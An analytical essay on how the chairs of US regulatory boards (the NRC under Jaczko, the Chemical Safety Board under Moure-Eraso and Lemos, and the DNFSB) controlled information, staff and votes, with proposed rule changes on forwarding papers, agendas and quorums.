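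The vote on the licensing board's refusal also stalled. The commission's procedures gave members 10 business days to vote and required a majority to approve delays. Jaczko voted in late August, withdrew his vote on 30 August and voted again on 29 October. Ostendorff asked him five times that autumn when the commission would finish. Jaczko said he feared that a two-two tie would leave the board's decision unsettled, though Bell said a tie usually upholds the decision under review. By June 2011, ten months after the voting began, the commission had still not issued a final order.

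Bell put only part of the blame for this on Jaczko. He found that the commission enforced its voting rules inconsistently. By custom, it also made a vote final only once every commissioner agreed on the wording of the order, so any of them could hold up a decision. The chair was in the best position to do so.

### What Bell found about Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan and led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Jaczko led the NRC's response until 16 May, when its operations centre stopped monitoring events around the clock. According to the American Geosciences Institute, the other commissioners said he had invoked his emergency authority, which let him make decisions without them. Bell received a complaint that Jaczko had no right to use emergency powers over a foreign plant that the NRC did not regulate, and that he had kept his colleagues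 poorly informed.

Accounts of Bell's conclusion differ. The Associated Press (2012) reported that he upheld Jaczko's declaration of an emergency. World Nuclear News' *Jaczko probe concludes* describes Jaczko's use of emergency powers as in line with a precedent from the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Why was Jaczko asked to resign?*, a post on Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear blog hostile to Jaczko, says the findings prove that he did not follow the law as written.

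Bell's own summary, in the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2012), supports none of these versions. It distinguishes the chair's ordinary executive powers (Section 2 of the 1980 plan) from the emergency powers (Section 3), which cover only facilities and materials that the NRC licenses or regulates.

Bell found that Jaczko never declared a Section 3 emergency. Jaczko had directed the staff's response and spoken to the public, which Section 2 allowed, and had made no policy decision on his own that affected the companies the NRC regulates. Bell therefore did not need the emergency powers to clear him. The 2001 precedent came from an earlier NRC general counsel, who approved the use of emergency powers after that year's attacks. Jaczko's general counsel admitted to Bell that extending them to plants outside the NRC's control "could be debated".

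Bell also found that Jaczko had made reasonable efforts to keep the other commissioners informed, through written updates and briefings for them and their staff. The Office of Edward Markey (2011), a Democratic congressman, had defended Jaczko on this point six months earlier.

The episode still exposed a gap in the law, because the plan does not require a chair to say that he is using his Section 3 powers. When Bell, members of Congress and a commissioner asked Jaczko whether he was using them, he did not answer clearly. The other commissioners therefore could not tell whether he owed them the report that must follow an emergency. A rule requiring the chair to declare an emergency in writing, and to say when it ended, would have prevented most of this dispute without slowing the response.

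### Staff papers, budgets and the agenda

The commissioners base most of their decisions on written staff papers, which normally include the staff's analysis and recommendations. Bell found that Jaczko had interfered with three of these papers.

The most important case concerned Fukushima. A task force of NRC staff had recommended safety changes at American plants, and in July 2011 the executive director of operations sent its report to the commissioners in a paper that included his and his deputy's views on how to carry out the recommendations. On Jaczko's orders, the staff withdrew the paper and sent it again without those views. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform described Jaczko as "shaking angry" with the deputy over a paper that staff had already changed substantially to suit him. According to the committee, the passage he objected to was only a suggestion.

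Jaczko also told a senior official to change the staff's recommendation in a second paper. He ordered staff to stop preparing a third, although Bell wrote that he did so only "initially".

Jaczko had some support for this control in the 1980 plan, which makes the chair responsible for "developing policy planning and guidance for consideration by the Commission". Bell found that the plan does not define those words or set limits on them. When Congress considered the plan in 1980, a Senate committee saw the chair as a conduit for information to the members, while a House committee expected the chair to guide, develop and present policy proposals. Two former NRC chairs told Bell that they had never altered the staff's views and had stated any disagreement in the voting record.

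Bell also asked former President Carter what he had meant by the plan. According to an extract in Atomic Insights' *President Carter's opinion of whether Jaczko exceeded authorities granted by Reorganization Act*, Carter said the chair should pass on the staff's recommendations as received and state any disagreement separately. He said the chair had no right to "obstruct, withhold, or delay" them, though the staff could not bypass the chair either. Carter's recollection three decades later does not settle the meaning of a law, and his plan contains no sentence that specific. But the two former chairs had worked this way, so the arrangement was at least practical.

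Bell found that withdrawing the Fukushima paper did not break the commission's procedures, because the task force's recommendations still came to a vote, but that removing the senior managers' views was inconsistent with what the commissioners expected to receive. The NRC's general counsel thought the commissioners had received the full access they were entitled to by law, because they eventually saw the deleted material and talked to the managers. The commissioners themselves said the memorandum that finally came with the report was "of no value".

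The general counsel's reading makes the right to information very weak, because a chair could remove advice from a paper and still comply with the law if the members happened to find it before they voted. Members would be less likely to find advice that the chair had hidden well.

Jaczko had similar control over the budget. He met with division heads to set priorities, received their proposals and then sent the resulting estimate to the other commissioners. Bell considered this the chair's prerogative. The commission could revise the estimate, but members would have trouble restoring a project if they never learned that a division had wanted it.

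Jaczko also planned the commission's agenda and sometimes decided that an issue was administrative and the members did not need a paper on it. Some of the people Bell interviewed accused him of suppressing papers and manipulating the order in which they arrived. Jaczko said he was setting priorities so the commission could work efficiently. Someone has to set priorities, as the NRC's troubles in the 1970s had shown. But a chair who decides which questions are worth a paper should at least tell the members which ones he has turned down.

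### The complaint and Jaczko's defence

In October 2011 the four other commissioners, two Democrats and two Republicans, wrote to the White House that Jaczko had "intimidated and bullied career staff" and that his conduct would harm the NRC's work of protecting the public. House investigators published their findings on 13 December, the day before the commissioners appeared at a House hearing. The investigators accused him of running the NRC almost as if he were its only head, and said his colleagues had to hold formal votes on matters they used to settle informally. They did not claim that he had made any plant unsafe, and said the staff's commitment had prevented that "thus far".

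Bell later identified more than 15 examples of Jaczko behaving towards senior managers and commissioners in ways that did not support an open working environment. Some of those involved believed he was trying to bully them into taking his side. Nobody told Bell that they would hesitate to bring Jaczko a safety problem, but some senior officials avoided him and might limit what they told him. Bell also found that Jaczko's testimony to Congress in December 2011 was inconsistent in five areas with what senior officials had told Bell's investigators. The officials may have remembered events differently, so the inconsistencies don't prove his critics' claim that he lied.

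At the House hearing, Jaczko said he had never heard the accusations of verbal abuse before. After Bell's second report, he again denied any wrongdoing. In *Statement of NRC Chairman Gregory B. Jaczko on the Report*, he pointed to the agency's high rating as a place to work and to what he called his "consensus-based leadership" after Fukushima. A survey of the whole agency is weak evidence of how he treated the few people who dealt with him directly, and the letter from all four of his colleagues is hard to reconcile with a claim of consensus.

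Jaczko's supporters in the Senate offered a better defence. The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Review of the NRC's Near-Term Task Force Recommendations for Enhancing Reactor Safety* (2017) records a December 2011 hearing at which Barbara Boxer said the four other commissioners had promised to act on some or all of the Fukushima recommendations within 90 days. More than a month after that deadline, they had adopted none. Jaczko had pressed for faster action. Bernie Sanders suspected that the real quarrel was over safety and openness, not personality. Jaczko had told the House hearing that his "philosophical" differences with the others were clear from their votes.

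That may explain some of the hostility, but it does not justify editing the staff's advice, because a chair who is right about safety can argue for his position in his own name and try to win the vote. By the time Bell's second report came out in June 2012, Jaczko had announced that he would resign once the Senate confirmed his successor.

### What to blame on the law and what on the man

Jaczko's predecessors worked under the same plan, and at least two of them did not interfere with the staff's papers. The law did not make the conflict inevitable, nor did it cause him to shout at people. A more patient chair might have explained the Yucca Mountain order to all four colleagues, lost the argument and accepted a vote.

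But a polite chair could have withheld the same information, and might have kept control for longer, since Jaczko's temper helped turn two members of his own party against him. The law left any chair room to decide what counted as policy guidance. It required the chair to inform the members but did not specify how much information was enough, and it gave them no quick way to enforce the duty.

His temper and the gaps in the law also made each other's effects worse. A manager who works for the chair and fears an outburst will hesitate to tell another commissioner something the chair has left out. A written right to information is then less useful to commissioners, even if nobody has formally refused to share information.

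The Yucca Mountain case shows that, under a strong-chair law, a formal investigation can find almost nothing illegal even when members say they cannot rely on the information they receive. It does not show how often strong chairs behave as this one did. The dispute was also unusually political, with the White House and much of Congress on opposite sides.

### Which rule would have changed the outcome?

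Direct access to the staff would probably have changed the least, because the commissioners already had a legal right to the agency's information. It helped them with the Fukushima paper, when they obtained the missing advice from senior managers, but it did not help Magwood with Yucca Mountain, because he thought Jaczko had already answered his question. Access also has drawbacks, as the DNFSB's staff found when members came to them looking for allies.

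A deadline for forwarding papers would have done more, if the staff's version had to reach all the members at the same time. Jaczko could then have attached a note explaining why he disagreed with the executive director, but he could not have removed the director's advice. The rule should also cover papers that the chair has told staff not to write. A short monthly list of those subjects, sent to every member, would be enough for members to ask why.

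A rule limited to staff papers would not have covered the Yucca Mountain order, which was an instruction to the staff, so the rule would have to cover important instructions too. It could require the chair to send every commissioner the exact text of any order to stop work on a pending licence application, five working days before the order takes effect. Magwood and Svinicki would then have seen in writing that the staff were about to stop the safety evaluation. They could have objected before the work ended, and Jaczko could not have relied on different conversations with different colleagues.

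A deadline alone may achieve little. In the stalled vote on the licensing board's decision, the commission ignored its deadline of 10 business days for months. A deadline for papers should therefore take effect automatically, with the staff sending the paper on the due date whether or not the chair has finished with it.

Letting any member put an item on the agenda would have helped most after 4 October. Ostendorff could already propose a vote, but his colleagues could defeat the proposal by not responding. An agenda rule like the CSB's would have brought the question before a meeting. If the NRC had also required each member to vote yes or no, Jaczko might well have lost, since Bell found that a majority disagreed with stopping the safety evaluation. Political pressure might still have saved him, but the public would at least have known which commissioners supported the decision.

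Automatic forwarding of papers and orders is the best of these rules because it works even when members don't yet suspect that anything is missing. Members should also have the right to force a vote, since they still need a way to stop an order once they know about it. The commission could adopt both rules by majority vote, but putting them in its own procedures may not be enough. When the four other commissioners agreed in 2011 to finish revising those procedures, Jaczko at first told the commission's secretary not to follow their direction. Congress could avoid that problem by putting both rules in the statute.

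## Whom do the staff serve when the law is vague?

A rule that requires staff to send papers to every member works only if the staff follow it when the chair tells them not to. Employees of the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) repeatedly had to choose between following the rules and obeying the chair from 2010 to 2015. The chair and his lawyer doubted the rules that the members had written to fill gaps in the agency's vague statute.

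Rafael Moure-Eraso, a professor of workplace health who had worked for two unions, became chair in June 2010. He relied on Daniel Horowitz, the managing director, and Richard Loeb, a lawyer he hired in early 2011. The other members at first were William Wark, William Wright, Mark Griffon and John Bresland, a former chair. By 2013 the only members were Moure-Eraso, Griffon and Beth Rosenberg, who had joined since. Griffon and Rosenberg had both been Moure-Eraso's graduate students.

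The fullest account of these years is the House Oversight Committee's *Whistleblower Reprisal and Management Failures at the U.S. Chemical Safety Board* (2014). Staff wrote it for two Republican committee chairmen, and it is hostile to Moure-Eraso throughout. Many of its witnesses had quit or lost duties under him. But it reproduces some of his emails, and Horowitz and Loeb confirmed important parts of it in interviews.

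### Board Order 28

In 2000 the Justice Department advised that a majority of the Chemical Safety Board's members should settle disputes over the limits of the chair's authority. The members did so in Board Order 28, which they adopted in August 2002 and amended in 2006. Like the current version, it required the members to vote on the annual budget, contracts above $50,000 and senior appointments.

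Moure-Eraso came into conflict with the order in February 2011, when he set out to hire Loeb into a senior executive post. The other members proposed a written vote to stop such hiring until the agency had a staffing plan. Moure-Eraso used his right as a member to move the vote to a public meeting. Christopher Warner, then general counsel, testified that Moure-Eraso had promised Bresland that nothing would happen before that meeting, and had then told the personnel director to complete the hiring quickly and quietly.

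The members withdrew their proposal and passed a new one. The next day Moure-Eraso told Warner he had lost confidence in him and asked him to resign. Warner had advised the members and processed their vote, which is ordinary work for a board's general counsel. He refused to resign. Loeb got his post anyway, and in autumn 2012 he replaced Warner as general counsel. Warner kept his pay but now handled mainly freedom-of-information requests and ethics questions. Horowitz denied that this was a demotion.

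From then on, employees with questions about the rules would normally ask a lawyer the chair had chosen. Loeb told the committee's investigators that some board orders referred to laws that had since changed and that others were "somewhat questionable as to their validity". Horowitz said that the agency followed "some" of Board Order 28 and that earlier chairs had also differed in how much they consulted the members about personnel.

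Loeb was right that an agency cannot follow an internal rule that conflicts with a newer statute. That is a reason to disregard the outdated clause or ask the members to repeal it, but it does not let a chair and his lawyer choose which other clauses to obey. Under the Justice Department's opinion, the members' reasonable reading of the statute prevailed over Loeb's.

Moure-Eraso did try to change the order by a vote. In November 2011 he proposed changes that included raising the limit on contracts. Bresland asked for a discussion, but a finance official said it never took place. At the hearing recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *Rebuilding the Chemical Safety Board* (2015), Moure-Eraso said he had later spent a year negotiating a new order with Griffon, who then voted against it. Griffon agreed that they had "grappled" with changes he could not accept. He said Moure-Eraso had then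 declared Board Order 28 invalid based on an opinion from the general counsel's office.

### An employee with two sets of instructions

The members' control over money failed in much the same way. In spring 2011 they had to approve the annual operating budget. The finance official, whom the House Oversight Committee calls Employee N, recalled giving them summary figures instead of the usual line items. Wright had questions, so in early May he moved the vote to a public meeting.

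Moure-Eraso then emailed Employee N and called the budget "impounded", a reference to a law that limits officials' power to withhold money Congress has provided. He ordered Employee N to start spending it. Moure-Eraso did have a problem, because one member could hold up a year's budget by asking for a meeting. But Employee N remembered that the voting period had about a week left, which gave Moure-Eraso time to answer Wright's questions. He could also have called the meeting.

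Employee N asked Horowitz for advice. According to Employee N, Horowitz blamed the dispute on members who were angry that Bresland was no longer chair. He said to follow orders and put any objections in a memo for the file.

The same thing happened in March 2012 with a public-relations contract worth more than $50,000. Moure-Eraso asked the members to approve it informally by email, and Bresland objected that the rules required a formal vote. Employee N asked a supervisor what to do, and within minutes Moure-Eraso wrote back with instructions to process the contract and take no advice from anyone else. Employee N processed it and reported it to the inspector general.

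That was probably Employee N's safest option. The chair could punish a refusal immediately, while the members who had written the rule supervised almost nobody and could offer little protection. Employee N had already lost part of an annual bonus, mainly for asking the White House budget office for advice, and lost several duties later in 2012. Other employees thought this was retaliation for questions about spending.

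### Keeping the staff away from the members

Board members who could not give the staff orders could still ask them questions, but they often got no answers. Wright wrote to Horowitz about the cost and purpose of the CSB's investigation of the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig explosion. Jeff Wanko, a former investigator, testified that Moure-Eraso told Horowitz not to reply.

In *Seventeen Months on the Chemical Safety Board*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Rosenberg wrote that Horowitz had emailed the staff in 2012, the year before she arrived, asking them not to communicate with members without his knowledge "as a courtesy". A manager has some reason to ask for this, since members can overload a small staff with separate requests. But CSB employees feared reprisals, and Rosenberg ended up meeting them outside the office or in the ladies' room.

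She also could not get votes scheduled. By her account, senior managers persuaded the chair to keep other members' items off public meeting agendas. The agency held no public business meetings during her time there because its leaders thought such meetings would air "dirty laundry".

Rosenberg believed that Moure-Eraso, the chair, had handed control of investigations to Horowitz, the managing director, and that senior staff had captured the agency. The House investigators put more of the blame on Moure-Eraso. Either way, Horowitz could ignore the other two board members only because the chair was the one who could give him orders.

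### The Chevron refinery fire

On 6 August 2012 a corroded pipe broke at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. The leak formed a cloud of vapour that engulfed 19 workers and caught fire. They all escaped without serious burns, but more than 15,000 local people went to hospital. Over the previous ten years, employees and company experts had told the refinery's managers at least six times to inspect the pipes that later leaked.

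The CSB held a public meeting in Richmond in April 2013. Rosenberg wrote that all three members blamed poor management decisions and expected the investigators to find out why managers had ignored the warnings. The interim report that month instead thoroughly explained how sulphur in crude oil had corroded the pipe. She worried that this would lead to recommendations for better pipes without changing how Chevron made decisions.

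The next report, which came to a vote on 15 January 2014, recommended that California adopt the "safety case" for its refineries. Under this system, a company must identify its main hazards and show a regulator that it can control them before it gets permission to operate. Britain, Norway and Australia use it. The draft drew on their experience but, according to Rosenberg, mentioned none of the drawbacks.

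Rosenberg thought the system would depend on a regulator with enough expert staff to reject a bad safety case. The United States had about 2,200 federal and state workplace inspectors for 130 million workers. The public would also be unable to read the companies' submissions. Wanko, also urging caution, told the committee that a fuel depot at Buncefield in England had exploded in 2005 despite operating under a safety case, which had not anticipated that kind of accident.

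The CSB's recommendations staff also had doubts. They told Rosenberg that the proposal did not follow from the evidence and that a senior colleague had forced it on them. Griffon moved to postpone the vote, and he and Rosenberg outvoted the chair. The table, based mainly on Rosenberg's account, shows the outcomes of the requests she and Griffon made before and after that meeting.

| Request | What happened |
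|---|---|
| Investigate Chevron's management | The first two reports largely left it out; the third covered some organisational problems |
| Hire a consultant on management | Rosenberg could not get support for it; Chevron did its own study in private |
| Postpone the vote on the safety case | Passed, two to one |
| Set up an expert panel | Senior managers thought it too complicated, because the law required open meetings |
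| Ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the safety case | Senior managers thought it too expensive |
| Hold a conference on the arguments for and against | The chair and senior managers did not want one |
| Provide more resources for California's safety inspectors | This eventually happened |

Griffon and Rosenberg could stop a report with their votes alone, but they could not get the safety case studied because the employees who would do that work answered to the chair. The day after the meeting, Moure-Eraso emailed the whole agency and accused the two of acting recklessly. They replied that they expected the staff to carry out the board's decision. According to Rosenberg, the board never approved the report, although it was still on the CSB's website in May 2016.

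The members unanimously approved the third Chevron report in January 2015. The Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Board Approves Chevron Refinery Final Report with a Unanimous Vote* (2015) lists shortcomings in Chevron's safety culture among the report's findings. Rosenberg, who had left by then, thought the report still did not explain who had ignored the warnings or what happened when engineers disagreed with managers.

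The dispute also delayed a report on a 2010 explosion that killed seven workers at the Tesoro refinery in Washington state. Moure-Eraso and Horowitz replaced a vote planned for 30 January 2014 with a "listening session", and Griffon and Rosenberg learned of the change from the press. The two voted for the report in May, after staff removed the term "safety case", which had appeared more than 50 times in the draft, according to Truthout's *The US Chemical Safety Board’s Turmoil Is Playing With Public Safety*. Their votes had given them enough power to bargain over the wording, but much of the argument for the safety case system stayed in.

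### The charge that the members were obstructing reform

Some staff thought Griffon and Rosenberg were the problem. In February 2014 the CSB's four investigation team leaders sent them a signed memorandum, which Truthout published. They accused Rosenberg of telling investigators in Denver that she was working to remove Moure-Eraso and Horowitz and was interested in becoming chair. They also wrote that she had promised two employees she would vote for the Chevron report, in one case hours before the meeting.

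Their charges against Griffon were more serious. They wrote that he had held up one report so that Horowitz would not get credit for it, and had asked the head of the Denver office to slow down others because finished reports made the chair look good. They also complained in their Chemical Safety Board memorandum that both members had supported new investigations that added to the backlog, or had failed to oppose them.

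Moure-Eraso told Truthout that he saw the safety case as a way to prevent accidents instead of just reacting to them. Several environmental groups supported it, while Chevron and the American Petroleum Institute wanted to stop or delay it. Bresland, by then a consultant to Chevron, presented a letter against it from Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT. She had written the letter at the request of an acquaintance at a large company. The staff therefore had some reason to suspect that industry was behind the delay. But the United Steelworkers' national leaders also opposed the proposal, because they doubted American unions were strong enough to make it work.

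Rosenberg denied the allegations and said one of the four authors had bullied the others into signing. Employees who spoke anonymously to Truthout called the bullying claim baseless. Griffon did not return Truthout's message. In their written reply to the team leaders, the two members disagreed with "many of your contentions" but did not answer them one by one. They said they could not meet to discuss the memorandum until April.

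The memorandum deserves some weight because its authors signed it and described particular conversations, but they also had an interest in the outcome, since the members were holding up their teams' work. If Griffon privately asked an office to slow its reports, he was wrong, because no board vote had authorised it. That would not make the members' questions about the safety case unreasonable, and the chair could have tested the members' motives by letting the study go ahead.

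### The vote of January 2015

Rosenberg resigned on 31 May 2014, blaming the "ill-defined role of board members". She testified at a House hearing in June, where members of Congress from both parties criticised the agency's management. Moure-Eraso later said the hearing had humbled him. He hired consultants and set up a committee of employees to improve the workplace.

On 28 January 2015 the board met in Richmond to approve the final Chevron report. The Chemical Safety Board's notice, *Sunshine Act Meeting* (2015), had announced that vote. Late in the evening Manuel Ehrlich, a new member from the chemical industry, read out a summary of a motion, and Griffon received a 22-page package he had never seen. The motion cancelled 18 board orders, including Board Order 28, gave the chair control of large contracts and senior appointments, and closed three old investigations. Griffon tried to postpone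 it but lost, and it passed by two votes to one.

The Senate had confirmed Rick Engler on the same day as Ehrlich, but he was still about a week from taking his seat. The motion would probably have tied if he had voted against it. He told Congress in March that the board should rescind the motion.

Ehrlich blamed much of the agency's trouble on "confused and ambiguous lines of authority". He thought some members had worked with a few career employees to undermine the chair. Moure-Eraso said the motion was for future chairs, since he had only weeks left, and that it followed the NTSB's example. The comparison is incomplete, because the NTSB's law requires its chair to follow the board's policies. The CSB's law has no such clause, and the motion removed much of what the members had written in its place.

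Ehrlich proposed the order and a majority adopted it, though the House Oversight Committee's press release *Chemical Safety Board Improvements Occurring in Response to Committee Oversight* (2015) later said Moure-Eraso had passed it "without any notice to the Board". A majority may choose to leave more to the chair, so the decision was easier to defend than the procedure. A rule requiring a few weeks' notice would have given Griffon time to read the motion and Engler a chance to vote on it.

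Moure-Eraso told the March hearing that members who disliked the change could vote to reverse it. On 6 May, after he had left, Engler and Griffon voted to reverse it over Ehrlich's objection. The Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Motions and votes during May 6, 2015 public meeting* (2015) records that they restored the cancelled orders but accepted that the January order had been in force until then. They also agreed to use two of the three closed cases in a safety study.

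### The backlog, departures and morale

Moure-Eraso had made real progress on the backlog, much of which he had inherited. He told the House Oversight Committee in March 2015 that open investigations had fallen from 22 when he arrived to six, and that the agency had finished a record eight in the previous nine months. The fall includes the three cases that the January vote closed without a report, as Safety+Health's *CSB cancels 3 investigations amid board dissent* confirms.

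The investigations that the CSB finished often took years. Under earlier chairs the goal had been 12 to 18 months, but the Tesoro report took four years. The Deepwater Horizon investigation caused part of the delay. A Democratic House committee chairman had asked for it, but Congress provided no extra money. By December 2013 it had cost $4.25 million, while the agency's yearly budget was about $11 million. Horowitz agreed that it had slowed other work.

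Staff departures added to the delay. The House Oversight Committee reported that at least nine employees had resigned or asked to leave the Washington office since Moure-Eraso's arrival, and that the number of investigators had fallen from 11 to three by early 2013. The investigator count probably covers only Washington, since Rosenberg put the agency's total at about a dozen.

Several investigators said they had left because Horowitz belittled their expertise and second-guessed their work. Rob Hall, who had led the Tesoro investigation, took a pay cut to leave. Horowitz acknowledged "a bit of an exodus" and said it had set back some cases, but he attributed it partly to different philosophies of investigation. Whatever their cause, the departures hurt the agency because new investigators could not revisit the original scene or easily repeat the interviews.

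Morale at the CSB was very low. Jason Chaffetz, who chaired the March hearing, said that only 26 percent of employees were satisfied with their senior leaders and that the agency ranked last in the federal government for satisfaction in 2014. Vantage, a consulting firm the agency had hired, reported in February 2015 that 80 percent of employees felt great frustration with top leadership and that 47 percent saw a climate in which leaders discouraged dissent.

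Moure-Eraso and Ehrlich said two employees had secretly altered Vantage's report, adding criticism and removing signs of progress. Moure-Eraso asked the inspector general to investigate. The allegation is a reason for some caution about Vantage's figures, but the government's own survey also showed serious discontent. Vantage found that 80 percent of employees thought conflict among the members was hurting the agency, though this does not show which members they blamed.

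### The chair's resignation and Rosenberg's remedies

At the March hearing, both parties called for Moure-Eraso to leave, and the White House put pressure on him. ISHN's *Chemical Safety Board chairman is leaving* (2015) reports that he announced his departure that month, about three months before his term ended. In a later statement, the Chemical Safety Board called his departure a "forced removal" by the president. Horowitz stopped coming to the office in June and was recommended for dismissal, but the agency's website still listed him as managing director in May 2016.

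Rosenberg wrote that the atmosphere had since become relaxed and open, but she wanted changes that would outlast the new leaders. Some of her proposals in Issues in Science and Technology concern only the board's members. She wanted the White House and Congress to consider candidates' character and leadership as carefully as their careers, and an outside body to train new members in how a board works. She had received no orientation herself. Training would help, but the rules would need to be settled first, because Warner and Loeb would have taught her very different things about Board Order 28.

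She also proposed a two-year term for the chair, which the president could extend. This would change the law, which gives CSB members, including the chair, five-year terms. Under her proposal, Moure-Eraso's first term would have ended in June 2012, after the disputes over Loeb and the budget but before the Chevron fire. A president who paid little attention to the CSB might have renewed it anyway, and a chair who wanted renewal would have more reason to please the president than to please the other members.

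Her remaining proposals would change the agency's procedures:

- regular public meetings to discuss investigations before staff draft the reports
- publication of draft reports at least a month before a vote
- a public file of the evidence in each investigation
- a fixed process for settling disagreements between members on expert questions
- public votes in which members explain their positions

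The members can adopt all of these without Congress. After restoring the old orders, Engler and Griffon passed a formal rule that required regular meetings and let members put items on the agenda. Engler had told Congress that regulations would be harder to change quietly than board orders, because the public could comment first. A regulation would make another surprise repeal less likely, but a chair who controlled the staff could still fail to carry out the regulation.

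None of Rosenberg's proposals settles whose instructions an employee must follow. Congress could settle this by making the members' orders binding on the chair and staff until the members repeal them or a court strikes them down. It could also require a majority of the members to approve the general counsel, as it does at the NRC and the DNFSB, and protect employees who refuse to break a board order. Under these rules, Employee N would have had a legal reason to delay the public-relations contract until the members voted.

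## What is left of a board when seats are empty?

Each empty seat on a board changes which of the remaining officials can block the others. Making the members' orders binding on the chair achieves little if too few members remain to defend them. The CSB has not had all five members since 2011, according to AIHA, and the DNFSB has lacked a full board since before the COVID-19 pandemic.

When a five-seat board has only three members, the other two can outvote the chair. If one of those two leaves, the chair and the remaining colleague can tie, and at the CSB a tied vote means no action. A tie usually helps the chair, who goes on directing the staff while the colleague can't force a change. But the colleague can still block anything that needs the board's approval, such as a large contract or a final report. If that colleague leaves too, the agency's quorum rule determines whether the chair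 can approve everything alone or almost nothing.

### Katherine Lemos as a "quorum of one"

The CSB had a single member for 21 months. The Senate confirmed Katherine Lemos as chair in March 2020, and the only other member, Kristen Kulinowski, stepped down on 1 May. Lemos said the agency would continue its investigations, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board moving forward with ‘quorum of one,’ adds staff*.

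Her claim that she alone made a quorum had a legal basis, because the CSB's regulation lowers the quorum when fewer than three members are in office. But the claim was more consistent with the regulation's wording than with the purpose of a quorum.

In April 2021 Lemos approved a new version of Board Order 28, the members' rule on the division of powers. The Hill's *Inside the contentious Trump-Biden appointee fight on the chemical safety board* reports that it gave the chair sole control of the budget and of spending above $50,000, both of which had required a board vote. It also let the chair issue letters of reprimand to other members, and let members report each other to the FBI, the White House or Congress for offences such as disclosing nonpublic information. The EPA's inspector general had complained in 2018 that the chair could not hold members accountable. Lemos's order let the chair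 do so, but nobody it would bind had voted on it.

A CSB spokesperson told The Hill that Lemos had not written the order, and that it was based mainly on work by the general counsel's office and followed Congress's original intent. But the general counsel's post had been empty since November 2020 and the managing director's since July 2019, so the agency also lacked two of the officials best placed to question the chair.

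Her spending also drew criticism. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, an advocacy group, reported that by May 2021 she had spent $33,000 on travel, mainly between her home in California and Washington. It also reported nearly $20,000 in office renovations, despite a $5,000 cap. The agency said its travel budgets followed federal rules. For most of that time she was the only board member, so no other member could ask about the spending.

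Supporters of a single head might expect the CSB to have worked faster without disputes among its members. The table's figures come from the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Special Review of the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Capabilities* (2022).

| Fiscal year | Members at end of period | Professional staff | Open investigations | Reports issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 | 29 | 9 | 3 |
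| 2019 | 3 | 28 | 6 | 3 |
| 2020 | 1 | 33 | 16 | 1 |
| 2021 | 1 | 28 | 13 | 3 |
| 2022 (to 30 June) | 3 | 30 | 17 | 0 |

The agency did not speed up, but there were several reasons for this. It sent investigators to seven new incidents in 2020, up from four the year before, and had been short of staff for years. Employees also told the inspector general's team that some reports needed another 18 months of revision because senior leaders kept changing the requirements. Adding two members in 2022 had not reduced the backlog by that June, but by then the new members were fighting with the chair.

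### Two votes against the chair

Steve Owens and Sylvia Johnson joined the CSB in February 2022. They said Lemos told them that members had three tasks: voting on reports, voting on recommendations and advocating for the agency. Paul Hill made much the same claim in 1999, and the Justice Department rejected it. The inspector general's review lacks Lemos's side because she did not make herself available for an interview.

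The new members spent about three months trying to negotiate. The agency's executive counsel told them their changes were a "nonstarter" for Lemos. On 6 May Owens submitted a revised order under an urgent procedure that let a majority adopt it as soon as their votes came in. The order would return control of the budget, the strategic plan and larger expenditures to the board, require a vote on key appointments and end the chair's power to reprimand members.

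Owens and Johnson voted for the proposed order on 17 May. A few hours later Lemos, the chair, voted to move the question to a public meeting, and the executive counsel declared the vote suspended. The inspector general concluded that the suspension was valid, because the CSB's regulation let any member do this and overrode the urgent procedure. He also found that the proposed order was consistent with the statute, so the majority was entitled to make the change.

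The regulation gave the board 90 days to hold the meeting. Lemos announced her resignation on 10 June, writing that the board's "recent priorities" had eroded her confidence in its ability to focus on its mission. She left on 22 July, 66 days after the vote and before the board was required to meet. The executive counsel signed the paperwork that day, and the order took effect. The CSB has since cut the limit to 60 days, according to the Federal Register. A 60-day limit would have required the board to take up the order by 16 July, while Lemos was still in office.

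### The CSB since 2022

Owens and Johnson also made sure that no later chair could do what Lemos had done. Under their order, a lone member could not:

- approve an investigation report
- approve or submit the budget
- sign a contract above $50,000
- appoint or remove the heads of major offices
- change a board order

The inspector general warned that these limits might make the agency hard to run. The rules have since loosened slightly. By May 2026, according to AIHA, a lone member could approve the budget but still could not approve a report or a safety recommendation.

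Catherine Sandoval became the Chemical Safety Board's third member in February 2023 and resigned in July 2025. Owens, now the chair, and Johnson have been the only members since, and both their terms end in February 2027, according to Safety+Health's *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board's effectiveness*. The White House has proposed giving the agency no money for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The Chemical Safety Board (2026) revised Board Order 28 again in June, and the text refers to how the agency would operate with no members.

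Two members who agree can still get work done. The CSB published its final report on a June 2025 furnace explosion at a Shell plant in Pennsylvania, with two recommendations to the company, according to Chemical Processing's *CSB Finds Engineering, HMI Issues in Shell Furnace Explosion*. It is also investigating a tank failure that killed 11 workers at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, in May 2026. An inspection months earlier had found that the tank's wall was thinning. The CSB's investigations took 22 months on average in the five years before the inspector general's 2022 review. At that pace, the Longview report would be ready in early 2028, a year after both members' terms end.

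### The DNFSB below its quorum

Unlike the CSB, the DNFSB needs three members to make formal decisions even when seats are empty, although fewer can hold hearings. On 20 October 2023 it announced that it had lost its quorum, and Patricia Lee's confirmation in July 2024 brought it back to three members. It lost its quorum again when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired on 31 January 2025, according to the DNFSB (2025). Lee and Thomas Summers remained, and Summers became acting chair.

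The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's statute lets the chair use the board's powers for up to a year after the quorum is lost, in consultation with another member. Before making a formal recommendation or starting a new investigation, the chair must notify the defence committees in Congress that there is no quorum, wait 30 days, and get another member's agreement. The chair must then report each recommendation or investigation to the committees within another 30 days.

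Two members could therefore keep the board working, but one could not, because a lone member had nobody to consult. Summers's term ended on 18 October 2025. The statute lets a member stay after a term expires only if leaving would cost the board its quorum, and as Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 36 No. 38* pointed out, the board had already lost its quorum. The rule would have let a third member stay, but it forced out the second, even though the substitute arrangement needed two. Without that restriction, Summers and Lee could have kept making recommendations until 31 January 2026, when the year ran out.

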